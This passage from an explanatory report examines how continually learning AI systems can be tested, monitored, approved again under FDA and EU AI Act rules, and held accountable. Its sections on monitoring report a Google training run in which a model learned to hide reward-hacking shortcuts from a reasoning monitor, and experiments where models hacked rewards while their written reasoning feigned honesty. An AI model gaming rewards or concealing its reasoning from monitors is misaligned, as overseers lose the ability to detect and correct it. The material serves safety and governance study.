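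They simulated software that sorts patients into ill and healthy. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients it detects, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version was acceptable if it was no more than five points worse on either measure and better on at least one. The six approval rules differed mainly in which earlier versions the new one had to match:

- "Blind" approved every update, and "Fixed" approved none.
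- "Reset" compared an update with the last approved version.
- "Baseline" compared it with the original version.
- "BAC" compared it with every approved version, and limited the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time.
- "BABR" made similar comparisons but allowed more chances for error after a proven improvement.

In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each proposal. Each proposal was acceptable compared with the last version, but any two in a row left both measures lower. In another, proposals improved for a while and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. In a third, the developer retrained a model on growing amounts of data, so updates tended to help. The table gives the results for sensitivity.

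| Rule | Declining proposals, final | Alternating proposals, final | Growing data, average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | no better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |

Under Reset, sensitivity fell by about seven points and specificity by almost as much, even though the rule tested every update. Baseline prevented that decline, but it cannot protect later gains because it compares updates only with the original. If software improves from 70% to 80%, Baseline with a five-point margin would still accept an update that scores 65%. BAC would require at least 75%, because it also compares the update with the best approved version.

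When updates tended to help, approving everything gave the best results and freezing gave by far the worst, with the strict rules in between. When proposals alternated, Reset, the rule that allowed bio-creep, did slightly better than the strict rules. The best rule therefore depends on how often the developer proposes harmful updates, which the developer may not know.

BAC gives the developer a fixed allowance for error. Each test uses part of it, and the developer gets that part back once the test drops out of the window. If the window never ended, the allowance would run out and BAC would stop approving even good updates. Feng and colleagues conclude that neither BAC nor BABR can control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement. They suggest that experts could do a thorough review every couple of years, with an automatic rule deciding on updates in between.

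The guarantees also assume fairly stable conditions. In a simulation where the versions' relative merits kept changing, BAC approved bad updates that looked good at the time. Sensitivity averaged 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for software that never changed. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), confirms that the earlier guarantees hold only if the data keep the same distribution, and looks for approval rules that work without this condition. Thomas and colleagues similarly assume that the future will resemble the past. This assumption is awkward for continual learning, because the main reason to let a system keep learning is that the world changes.

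These results come from simulations of a simple classifier with two measures. A general-purpose assistant would need many more, and that would create more ways for an update to look acceptable while something important declines.

### Watching without too many false alarms

Since some harmful updates will pass any practical test, the developer also has to monitor the system in use. A standard statistical test for a decline in results has its stated false-alarm rate only if the developer runs it once, at a time chosen in advance. Repeating the test every day on the accumulated results makes a false alarm more likely. Ten repetitions raise a 5% false-alarm rate to about 19%, and a developer who keeps testing indefinitely will almost certainly get a false alarm eventually.

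Sequential tests solve this problem. One kind works like a series of fair bets against the claim that the system is still all right. Suppose testing found that an assistant fails on 2% of tasks, and the developer wants to know if the rate has doubled to 4%. The monitor starts with a stake of 1. After each failure it multiplies the stake by 0.04/0.02 = 2, and after each success by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. If the true rate is still 2%, the expected multiplier is

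0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 0.04 + 0.96 = 1,

so on average the stake neither grows nor shrinks. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 to one in 20. The developer can check after every task for years, raise the alarm at 20, and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole period.

If the failure rate is 4% from the start, this monitor takes roughly 400 tasks to raise the alarm. If the rate doubles to 4% only after 1,000 normal tasks, the stake will typically have shrunk to about 0.002 by then, and the monitor will need about 1,200 more tasks to detect the change. The developer can speed up detection by resetting the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but this removes the lifetime guarantee, and false alarms will occur from time to time.

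When an alarm shows that failures have become more common, the cause may be a harmful update or harder requests from users. In the earlier memory experiment, the Enron emails made failures more common in agents both with and without memory. To tell the two causes apart, the developer can run the current and original versions of the system on the same recent tasks.

Every such test requires knowing which tasks failed, and an expert may be needed to judge that. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe a method that reduces the amount of human labelling. A model labels all the cases, people label a small number, and the monitor combines the two sets of labels into a lower bound on the current risk that stays valid under continuous checking. How much the method reduces human labelling depends on how good the model's labels are.

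Banerjee and Raju's own proposal, CENTRY, would also try to identify the cause of a problem. It predicts how an AI system and its surroundings will interact, measures how far events differ from the prediction, and estimates whether the data, the hardware or the model is the likely source of the risk. It can then change how the system uses that component. The paper proves limits on false alarms and on the delay before detection, under stated assumptions, and works through an illustrative example. It doesn't report a trial on a commercial assistant. Banerjee and Raju accept that behaviour alone may not reveal which component is at fault. CENTRY also keeps updating its predictions, so if a system gets worse slowly enough, the predictions could shift to match the worse behaviour.

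### Distance from the tested version

A developer can measure how much a system has changed without waiting for it to fail. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's post on deployment learning suggests drift bounds, which limit how far a system can measurably move from the version evaluators tested before it must be evaluated again. The post leaves the choice of distance open.

One candidate is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Suppose the tested assistant responds to a request that would delete files by asking first 90% of the time, deleting at once 8% of the time and refusing 2% of the time. After six months, the figures are 84%, 14% and 2%. The distance is half of 6 + 6 + 0, or six percentage points. The probability of any kind of answer to that request cannot have changed by more than this distance.

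Such a limit is weak for rare harms. If the tested version gave a dangerous answer 0.1% of the time, a distance of six points would allow that to rise to 6.1%, which is 61 times as often. An average over many users can also hide a large change for a few. In Williams and colleagues' simulated therapy conversations, 2% of users were gullible. If a model changed its behaviour completely for those users and not at all for everyone else, the average distance would be only two points.

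A limit on how far a system's answers can differ from those of its original release would prevent most useful learning if it were tight enough to rule out rare harms, because an assistant that has learned a team's conventions also gives different answers. This distance is therefore better as a trigger for re-testing than as proof of safety. The developer can add other triggers, such as an alarm from a sequential test or a serious complaint, and decide beforehand whether each trigger leads to more tests, a pause in learning or a rollback.

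Too many triggers produce too many false alarms. If a developer checks 30 measures on each of 67 checkpoints and every check has a 5% false-alarm rate, the developer will get about 100 false alarms in two weeks. Staff who have investigated 100 harmless alarms are likely to look less carefully at the next one.

The Oxford post also recommends detailed logs of what a system learned from deployment. After an alarm, an investigator can use these logs to see what the system had learned shortly before, though the logs don't detect problems themselves.

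### When people's actions hide the errors

Monitoring compares what a system predicted or did with what happened next. But people act on the system's output, which changes what happens next. Feng and colleagues give the example of a blood test for cancer, which is checked against a doctor's diagnosis within 30 months. The diagnosis arrives late, and the test result meanwhile affects what patients and doctors do. For some patients, nobody may ever observe the outcome the software was supposed to predict.

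A hospital system might warn nurses that 100 patients are about to deteriorate, 60 of whom would do so without treatment. If the nurses act on the warnings and prevent 45 of those 60 cases, the records will show that 15 of the 100 patients deteriorated. The system will then appear to have been right 15% of the time, although it was right 60% of the time. Its apparent accuracy falls as the nurses prevent more cases.

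If the system is updated on those records, it learns that patients with these signs are usually fine. It then gives fewer warnings, and more patients deteriorate. An acceptance test on the same records would make things worse, because a new version that ignored the warning signs would appear to raise fewer false alarms than the current one. More data doesn't help, because every new record has the same fault.

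Human correction can also hide errors in an assistant's work. Suppose a coding assistant makes a serious mistake in 2% of its changes and a reviewer catches 90% of them. Faults then reach users in 0.2% of changes. If the assistant's error rate doubles to 4%, the rate reaching users rises to 0.4%, and a sequential test needs about ten times as many cases to detect the increase after review as it would before review. The rate reaching users also rises to 0.4% if the assistant stays the same but the reviewer becomes less careful and catches only 80% of mistakes, so figures on finished work cannot show which of the two has changed.

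The developer can partly solve this by recording the system's output before anyone changes it, along with what people did in response. In the hospital, experts could review a sample of warnings using only what was known at the time, and judge whether each was justified. The developer could also run a new version without showing anyone its warnings, so that they cannot affect the outcome, although nurses would still act on the old version's warnings and their own judgment. Withholding some warnings at random would give the clearest answer, but this is hard to justify when patients' lives are at stake. It is much easier to justify for low-stakes suggestions, such as autocomplete.

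### Practical obstacles to monitoring

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published report AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which surveys these problems. It draws on 87 papers and three 2025 workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Rao, Keller and colleagues found wide agreement that monitoring after release is necessary, but no settled methods or even common terms for it.

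Their six categories of monitoring cover whether a system still works as intended, whether its service is reliable, how it affects its users, whether it is secure, whether it follows the rules, and how it affects society. Most of the statistical tests above belong to the first category, and a system can pass all of them while still making its users dependent on it.

Some obstacles are technical. Drift is hard to detect, partly because a generative model can give different answers to the same question even when nothing has changed. Logs may be spread over many machines, which is a particular problem for a system that learns. To explain one bad answer from an assistant with memory, an investigator needs to know which weights were in use, what the memory contained at the time and what each tool returned, and these records may belong to three different companies. Rao and colleagues also note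 that it is hard to capture feedback loops between people and AI and to identify deceptive behaviour.

Other obstacles are organisational. Companies share too little information about data, model components and incidents, so a hospital may not learn that another has already seen the same fault. Organisations also struggle to hire people with the right skills. The experts left basic questions open, including how often to monitor, how much to leave to automated checks, and how to avoid putting too much of the work on users.

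The report records what practitioners said and what the literature describes, but it doesn't measure how often each obstacle causes a failure. It covers deployed AI in general. Continual learning makes it more urgent to decide how often to monitor, because a check every three months may be reasonable for a system that changes twice a year but not for one that changes several times a day.

### A penalty that hid shortcuts

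Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use automated monitors to search it for signs of bad behaviour. This works only while the reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and training can undermine that. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident in one training run at Google, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly also based on the model's written reasoning.

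According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms associated with reward hacking appeared 61% less often in the reasoning by the end of the run, but features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking had become 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious terms would have shown a large improvement while the problem got worse.

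Google compared this with a similar run that no longer based the penalty on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the change. It was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. The commentator thezvi, who quotes this policy in *Gemini 4 Argon*, thinks that such training has not yet damaged monitoring much in practice, but that reading a model's reasoning is becoming less reliable for other reasons. One may be that some models are good at controlling what they write. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, and that nobody knew when Google released it because the relevant benchmark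 did not exist.

Google's policy is harder to follow when a product learns from use. If a developer removes every conversation that a monitor flags from the next day's training data, shortcuts that the monitor misses stay in the data and still earn their reward. It is safer to investigate flagged conversations and then correct the reward. When Composer learned to make broken tool calls, Cursor penalised the broken calls, which a program can recognise whatever the model writes about them. The developer can also keep one monitor whose results never influence training or the choice of updates, and use it to check the others.

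Limiting how far a model can move from its original version may also make its written reasoning misleading. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* used open models to repeat earlier experiments. When the researchers penalized the models for moving away from the original, the models still learned to hack, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. One possible explanation is that reasoning makes up most of the text, so a model can stay close to the original by keeping its reasoning the same and changing only the part that earns the reward. A limit on drift that is measured from text could miss such a change.

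### Checking the mechanisms inside

If a model's written reasoning and ordinary behaviour can both mislead, a developer might turn to interpretability, the study of how a network's internal activity produces its output. The Oxford post proposes checking after each update whether the mechanisms that produce refusals are still intact.

The post gives three reasons why such checks could be better than testing behaviour. Nobody can try every possible prompt, but if 50 internal features produced refusals, a program could check all 50. The check could take little enough computation to run after every batch of updates. It might also give an early warning, because a mechanism could weaken considerably before the model began to fail ordinary tests.

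Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal in 13 open chat models depended largely on a single direction in the models' internal activity, and that removing this direction mostly stopped the models from refusing. To check for drift, a developer could measure how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie along that direction in the released model, then repeat the measurement after each update. A drop from ten units to four, for example, would be a good reason to run the full refusal tests. Banerjee and Raju mention PlugGuard, a tool that checks a language model's internal activity for signs of risky output while the model writes. But PlugGuard checks one answer at a time, and a drift check has to follow the same mechanism through many updates.

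The Oxford post acknowledges that mature methods for this don't exist. Current techniques describe a model that isn't changing. Learning might move refusal to a different direction, which would cause a false alarm. It might also leave the direction intact while other parts of the network stopped responding to it, which would cause no alarm. If a developer trained the model to keep the measured gap large, the measurement could also stop being useful, as the search for suspicious words did in Google's run.

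The check must be different for agents that learn through stored memory. Harmless coding lessons weakened SE-Agent's refusals without changing its weights, so a developer who inspected the weights would have found every mechanism intact. The developer would have to measure the model's internal activity with the agent's actual memory in the prompt, and repeat the measurement for each user with a different stored memory.

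## When must a changed system be approved again?

In most industries, a developer whose system has changed can decide for itself whether to keep the new version. Where the law requires approval before release, as it does for many medical devices, a regulator also has to decide whether that approval still covers the changed system. Requiring a new application for every change would make it impossible to keep a system that learned weekly on the market, but never requiring one would let a manufacturer win approval for one system and sell another. US and EU law have reached a similar compromise, in which the manufacturer describes future changes in advance and may then make them without applying again.

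### The three parts of a change plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new application before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a medical device. Since December 2022, federal law has exempted changes that follow a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA reviews and authorises together with the device. The FDA's current guidance for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and replaced a December 2024 version that had the same three-part plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance covers all three main routes by which such devices reach the US market.

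The first part, the description of modifications, lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make and the performance it expects from each. Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, making the device compatible with another make of scanner, and extending its use to a group of patients for whom data used to be scarce. Each change must keep the device within its intended use.

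The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test those changes. It covers the data, the retraining, the results a new version must achieve, and how the manufacturer will release the update and inform users. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance, so it cannot lower them after a disappointing test. Under the 2024 version, the manufacturer should also state whether it has a plan for rollback.

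In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks. Paulsen (2024), an FDA official, explains in the presentation *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* that the assessment should compare the unmodified device with versions that each have only one of the changes, and discuss how the changes affect one another and what they do together. If a plan permits ten independent changes, the manufacturer could end up selling any of 1,024 combinations (2¹⁰), and it cannot test them all. That is a good reason for the FDA's advice to include only a limited number of specific changes.

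Much of the guidance is only a recommendation, but ignoring an authorised plan has legal consequences. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application, and the FDA can ask a court to stop sales or seize devices. Changing the plan itself will usually require a new application too.

### A patient monitor inside and outside its plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples in the 2024 version is intensive-care software that reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The retrained model must produce significantly fewer of them, and its sensitivity may not fall more than a set margin below the original device's.

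If the original device has a sensitivity of 90% and the margin is two points, for instance, the manufacturer would have to show statistically that the new version detects at least 88% of unstable patients. Under the plan, the manufacturer compares each new version with the original device rather than the latest version, which prevents small losses in performance from accumulating over successive updates (bio-creep).

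In the first scenario, the retrained model passes. The manufacturer updates the label, tells users, records the change and releases the new version without applying to the FDA.

In the second, retraining leaves sensitivity and false alarms unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. To add this to the device's approved uses, the manufacturer needs a new authorisation, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The retraining was meant for something else, and the manufacturer found the new ability because people examined the result. If software had installed the update automatically after checking only the two planned measures, people might not have noticed it.

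A planned change can also fall outside the exemption. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The manufacturer then needs a new authorisation, even if the software has improved.

Manufacturers have used such plans for real devices. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026) describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The device is locked, so it does not learn in use. The updated version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, on patients whose data were not used in retraining. The manufacturer also checked that it was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. The fixed targets protect overall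 accuracy over many updates. The group comparison is weaker because it uses only the previous version, so small losses could add up over successive updates, a problem known as bio-creep.

### Automatic and site-specific updates

The FDA's guidance covers both updates that software makes automatically, which the agency also calls "continuous learning", and updates that people review first. A plan should state which kind each change is and how often updates will happen, which can range from less than once a year to continuously. The FDA accepts that automatic updates are more complex and suggests that manufacturers define boundaries for them and discuss them with the agency before applying.

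Paulsen lists what the FDA would probably consider in a plan for an adaptive device. The agency would ask how specific the planned changes can be, what limits apply to automatic updates, and how the manufacturer will monitor performance over time and at different sites. It would also ask how the manufacturer will keep labels current as the software changes, and whom it will notify if the device stops working as intended. The first question is the hardest to answer, because a manufacturer lets a device learn in use partly to find improvements it could not specify beforehand.

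A plan should also state whether an update is the same for every device or differs between hospitals or patients, and which local conditions justify a difference. In the ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains the software for patients with a particular condition and installs the new version only at the relevant sites. The manufacturer still tests the model before release, and the ventilator does not adjust its own model after each patient.

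Each local version needs evidence from the place where it is used, and there may not be much. If a hospital treats 30 patients with the condition in a year and the software's advice is right for 90% of them, the margin of error on that figure is about 11 percentage points, so the local version could become noticeably worse without the hospital being able to tell from its results. Pooling results from several hospitals gives a more precise average, but it can hide a bad version at one of them.

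### Few devices have a plan, and fewer learn in use

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examines how many manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had one. For 72% of the plans, the researchers found all four elements they looked for, which were a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. Some of the missing elements may exist in confidential documents, since the study examined public reporting.

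More recent figures suggest that use is growing. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), a consultancy's count, found that the records for 12 of the 86 AI devices authorised in the second quarter of 2026 (14%) referred to a plan. Such a reference may not mean the same thing as an authorised plan in the earlier study. Dabek and colleagues found the process generally accessible to manufacturers with different levels of experience and concluded that the barriers remain unidentified.

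Almost none of this experience concerns continual learning. In late 2024, the trade publication MedTech Dive cited Paulsen as saying that the FDA had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on overseeing medical AI after release, describes devices on the market as generally locked and says more than 1,500 had been authorised by June 2026. Adaptive devices were therefore very rare in mid-2026, if there were any, and the FDA's policy on automatic updates remained largely untested. The August 2025 guidance did not allow every kind of learning. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* (2026) stresses that an authorised plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted model replacement.

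### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies a similar idea to high-risk systems in many fields. Before release, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A system modified in this way counts as new and needs another assessment.

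*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, applies the definition to a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses the software to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates, it has probably made a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the software on the past year's applications, which could shift results between demographic groups, or lower the score needed for the shortlist, using a setting the vendor provided. The vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. Whether any of these changes is a substantial modification depends heavily on what the first assessment anticipated.

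Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial modifications if the provider "pre-determined" them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. CERRE concludes that learning from users' feedback may also be exempt, as long as the provider anticipated and assessed its effects and the system stays within the limits of that assessment.

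*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't specify how precise those limits have to be. A provider could write "accuracy may vary as the system learns" or give a minimum accuracy for every group of users. CERRE notes that this gives providers a strategic choice, since a broad first assessment means fewer new ones later. In the US, the FDA reviews the plan before it takes effect. Under the AI Act, providers assess most high-risk uses themselves, including hiring, so an outsider may not look at a vague plan until something has gone wrong.

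The exemption doesn't remove the provider's other duties, such as the duty in Article 15(4) to limit feedback loops in systems that keep learning. If the retailer's software learned from which applicants became good employees, it would receive data only on people it had helped to shortlist, so the data wouldn't show which applicants it had wrongly ranked low. The provider could plan for this learning in advance and still break Article 15(4) by doing nothing about the loop. One remedy is to interview a small random sample of low-ranked applicants.

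Frequent updates also make it harder to separate testing from release. A company that trains each checkpoint on users' responses to the previous one is testing each version while selling it. The Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE warns that a strict reading would burden companies that try new versions on some of their users, while a lenient one would weaken the Act.

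None of these duties applied to high-risk systems in late 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an article in the National Law Review. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE recommends that the guidelines list changes that do and do not count as substantial, with numerical thresholds where possible.

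*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) explains that the EU reform would also introduce predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Manufacturers often sell a static model because of the cost of reassessment, according to the paper. It identifies the plans' main weakness as helping only with changes that a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies, which makers of innovative devices often cannot do.

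### One permitted update in a hospital

Even a well-planned update can cause trouble outside the system it changes. In CERRE's second case, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors, each of which has passed its own assessment:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before an operation.
- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious with patients whom System A rates as high-risk.
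- System C watches patients on the ward afterwards. It sounds an alarm sooner for high-risk patients and later for low-risk ones, to spare nurses unnecessary alarms.
- System D helps to allocate beds, partly on the basis of System C's results.

The provider of System A recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. System A's change plan covers the update, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But System A's scores now mean something slightly different, and Systems B and C may receive inputs outside the range on which their providers validated them. CERRE says that System C's performance may decline as a result, although nobody has changed System C itself.

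Suppose System C uses its stricter alarm settings for patients with a risk above 10%. An 82-year-old who used to score 12% now scores 8%, which is more accurate, so System C switches to looser settings and sounds the alarm later. System D may then receive a late warning and give the patient's intensive-care bed to someone else. The old error had given this patient extra protection because the vendor had tuned System C's settings to similarly inflated scores.

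Every provider in this case could have followed its plan. The harm comes from the connection between systems, but a conformity assessment covers one system at a time. Article 72 requires providers to monitor interactions with other AI systems where relevant, so the provider of System C might discover the problem, but only after the update is in use. The hospital could avoid some of the risk by keeping the old version of System A running until the other vendors have tested their systems with the new scores. If System A learned continuously, the vendors would have to repeat those tests after every significant shift.

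### Aviation starts with systems that have stopped learning

US aviation law also distinguishes between minor and major changes to an aircraft's design. A minor change has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as strength, reliability or handling. Every other change is major and needs more thorough approval. This works when engineers propose a change and calculate its effects, but a flight controller that keeps learning could alter an aircraft's handling during a flight, before anyone has classified the change.

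The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) includes among its guiding principles a distinction between "learned" AI, which is static in use, and "learning" AI, which continues to change. It favours an incremental approach, starting with less risky uses. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's March 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models trained before they enter service and leaves learning during operation for later.

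Aviation is cautious about learning controllers even though NASA had flown a working prototype two decades earlier. NASA's flights were for research, and an airline would need evidence that every state the controller might learn is safe, or a backup that can rescue the aircraft from any of them.

### General-purpose models and the developer's own judgement

Medical and aviation rules compare a changed system with an approved one. Regulators usually haven't approved a general-purpose assistant for any particular task, so there is no approved version to compare it with. CERRE observes that the AI Act's test for substantial modification therefore does not fit these systems well. A company that builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It is less clear what happens when personnel staff gradually start asking an office assistant to compare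 candidates. An assistant with memory could complicate the question further, because it might learn the department's criteria and begin to offer rankings that nobody set it up to produce.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, relies on updated reports for the most capable general-purpose models. A developer that signs the code must explain to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable, and must revise that explanation when there is reason to think it no longer holds. One such reason is a material change in the model's abilities or tendencies, for example through further training or new tools. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment before release. It must also generally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

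Learning that updates a model's weights would appear to count if it materially changes the model, since the code is concerned with what has changed in the model. But when checkpoints are frequent, each one may be too small to be a material change. The six-month update limits how long these accumulated changes can go unreported. The case for counting notes that build up in one user's memory is weaker, because they change that user's copy but not the shared model.

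California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but it requires large developers to publish how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer could sensibly set a limit on the total change since its last report, but it could also compare each version only with the one before, so that a series of small updates never reaches the threshold.

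### The Lawfare argument about models that train in use

Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, that weight learning would undermine this whole approach to regulation. He calls weight learning "test-time training" because the model keeps training while people use it.

His argument starts with how the law chooses which models to regulate. Both SB 53 and parts of the AI Act use the amount of training computation as a rough measure of a model's abilities. That measure becomes less reliable if a model acquires abilities later. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and counts further training by the developer, but updates from use would add very little. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 100 billion weights that learned from 5 billion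 tokens per update would need about 3 × 10²¹ operations each time. With an update every five hours, the model would take about 19 years to add 10²⁶ operations, although it could learn something dangerous in its first month. The gap matters most for models that start below the threshold, since the law already covers those above it.

Audits before release have the same weakness. A model might be unable to help anyone build a biological weapon when auditors test it, but slowly gain that ability while being used in a pharmaceutical company's laboratory. And if each person's use changes their copy of the model, there will be at least as many models as users, which Wilf-Townsend thinks could end regulation based on models.

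Some lawyers and researchers already prefer to regulate the company instead of the model, by setting rules for how it tests, secures and releases its products. Wilf-Townsend argues that continual learning could weaken this approach too, because important changes would happen after the company had finished this work. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, are more hopeful about regulating companies. They agree that a safe model could drift into unsafe behaviour through deliberate manipulation or the accidental loss of safety training. But they recommend monitoring after release and adding rules for companies, cloud services and complete AI systems to the existing rules for models.

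Which of them is right depends largely on where the learning happens. If a model learns on its developer's servers, as in Cursor's live training, the developer still chooses the reward, the limits and the timing of updates, and a regulator can set rules for those choices. If people download a model and it learns on their own computers, the developer may never see the changed version, and rules for developers can only affect how easily the model changes. Wilf-Townsend raises both possibilities and doesn't predict which will prevail. He also accepts that learning may be harmless, or little more than a better memory.

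He expects pressure for continuous monitoring, for inspection of individual users' copies, and for limits on how developers let models change. Inspecting a personal copy could reveal a lot about its owner, so it is probably better to start with the limits, which also apply to every copy at once.

### What a plan can cover

A plan works best when the manufacturer can name the change, test for its likely harms and get reliable results soon enough to act on them. Retraining the patient monitor to reduce false alarms meets all three conditions. The software has one narrow task, and a hospital can usually tell within hours whether a patient became unstable, although treatment after an alarm can make this unclear.

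A manufacturer could try to extend the method to open-ended learning by setting limits on the results instead of specifying the changes. A plan might allow a diagnostic device to learn anything as long as its sensitivity stays above 90% and its specificity above 80%. This is close to the boundaries the FDA suggests for automatic updates, and it is reasonable for a device whose important failures all show up in those two figures. It is much riskier for an agent. SE-Agent kept solving software problems while its refusals weakened, so a plan based on coding results would have allowed the change. The developer could add a requirement about refusals to the plan, but only after realising that what the agent learns from ordinary coding might affect them.

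A plan also can't list changes that somebody else will make. Many new medical products use a language model from another company, which may update or withdraw it on its own schedule. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The paper sets no policy and was open for comment until 19 October. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that manufacturers might have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) says that such a device could also change through its prompts, its guardrails or the way it retrieves information.

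Some lawyers think there is a more fundamental problem than the plans. Makers bring most AI devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Kim (2026) argues that equivalence is fundamentally incompatible with machine learning, and that the FDA is wrong to regulate medical AI as a device at all. This seems too strong for locked software, since the patient monitor's plan shows that a fixed original can be a useful standard for later versions. Kim's objection is more persuasive for a system that learns without a defined goal, because it may soon do things that can't be compared with anything the original did.

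The FDA's discussion paper considers another approach, a "competency assessment" based loosely on how medicine trains and licenses doctors. A licence covers a doctor who will go on learning, so this approach suits continual learning better than equivalence does. But a doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients, while a shared update can spread a fault to every hospital using the device in a day. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This would protect patients only if somebody notices when a device slowly gets worse. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture gradual decline, because nobody has to report it.

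## Who is accountable for what a system learned after release?

Approval rules aim to prevent harm. When a system injures someone because of behavior it learned after release, people also want to know who should pay for the injury and whether anyone deserves blame. Some philosophers think there may be a "responsibility gap", meaning that no person can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does.

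### Matthias's argument, step by step

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the premise that a person can fairly be held responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets that condition. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and so is responsible for the result of switching it on. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible for the flaw. If neither is at fault, as when a remotely driven Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, society bears the loss.

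Learning in use weakens the case for blaming either the operator or the manufacturer. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower learn from the building's traffic, and one of them leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. Nobody in the building gave a wrong command. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. The delay doesn't show that the engineers did poor work either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors to improve.

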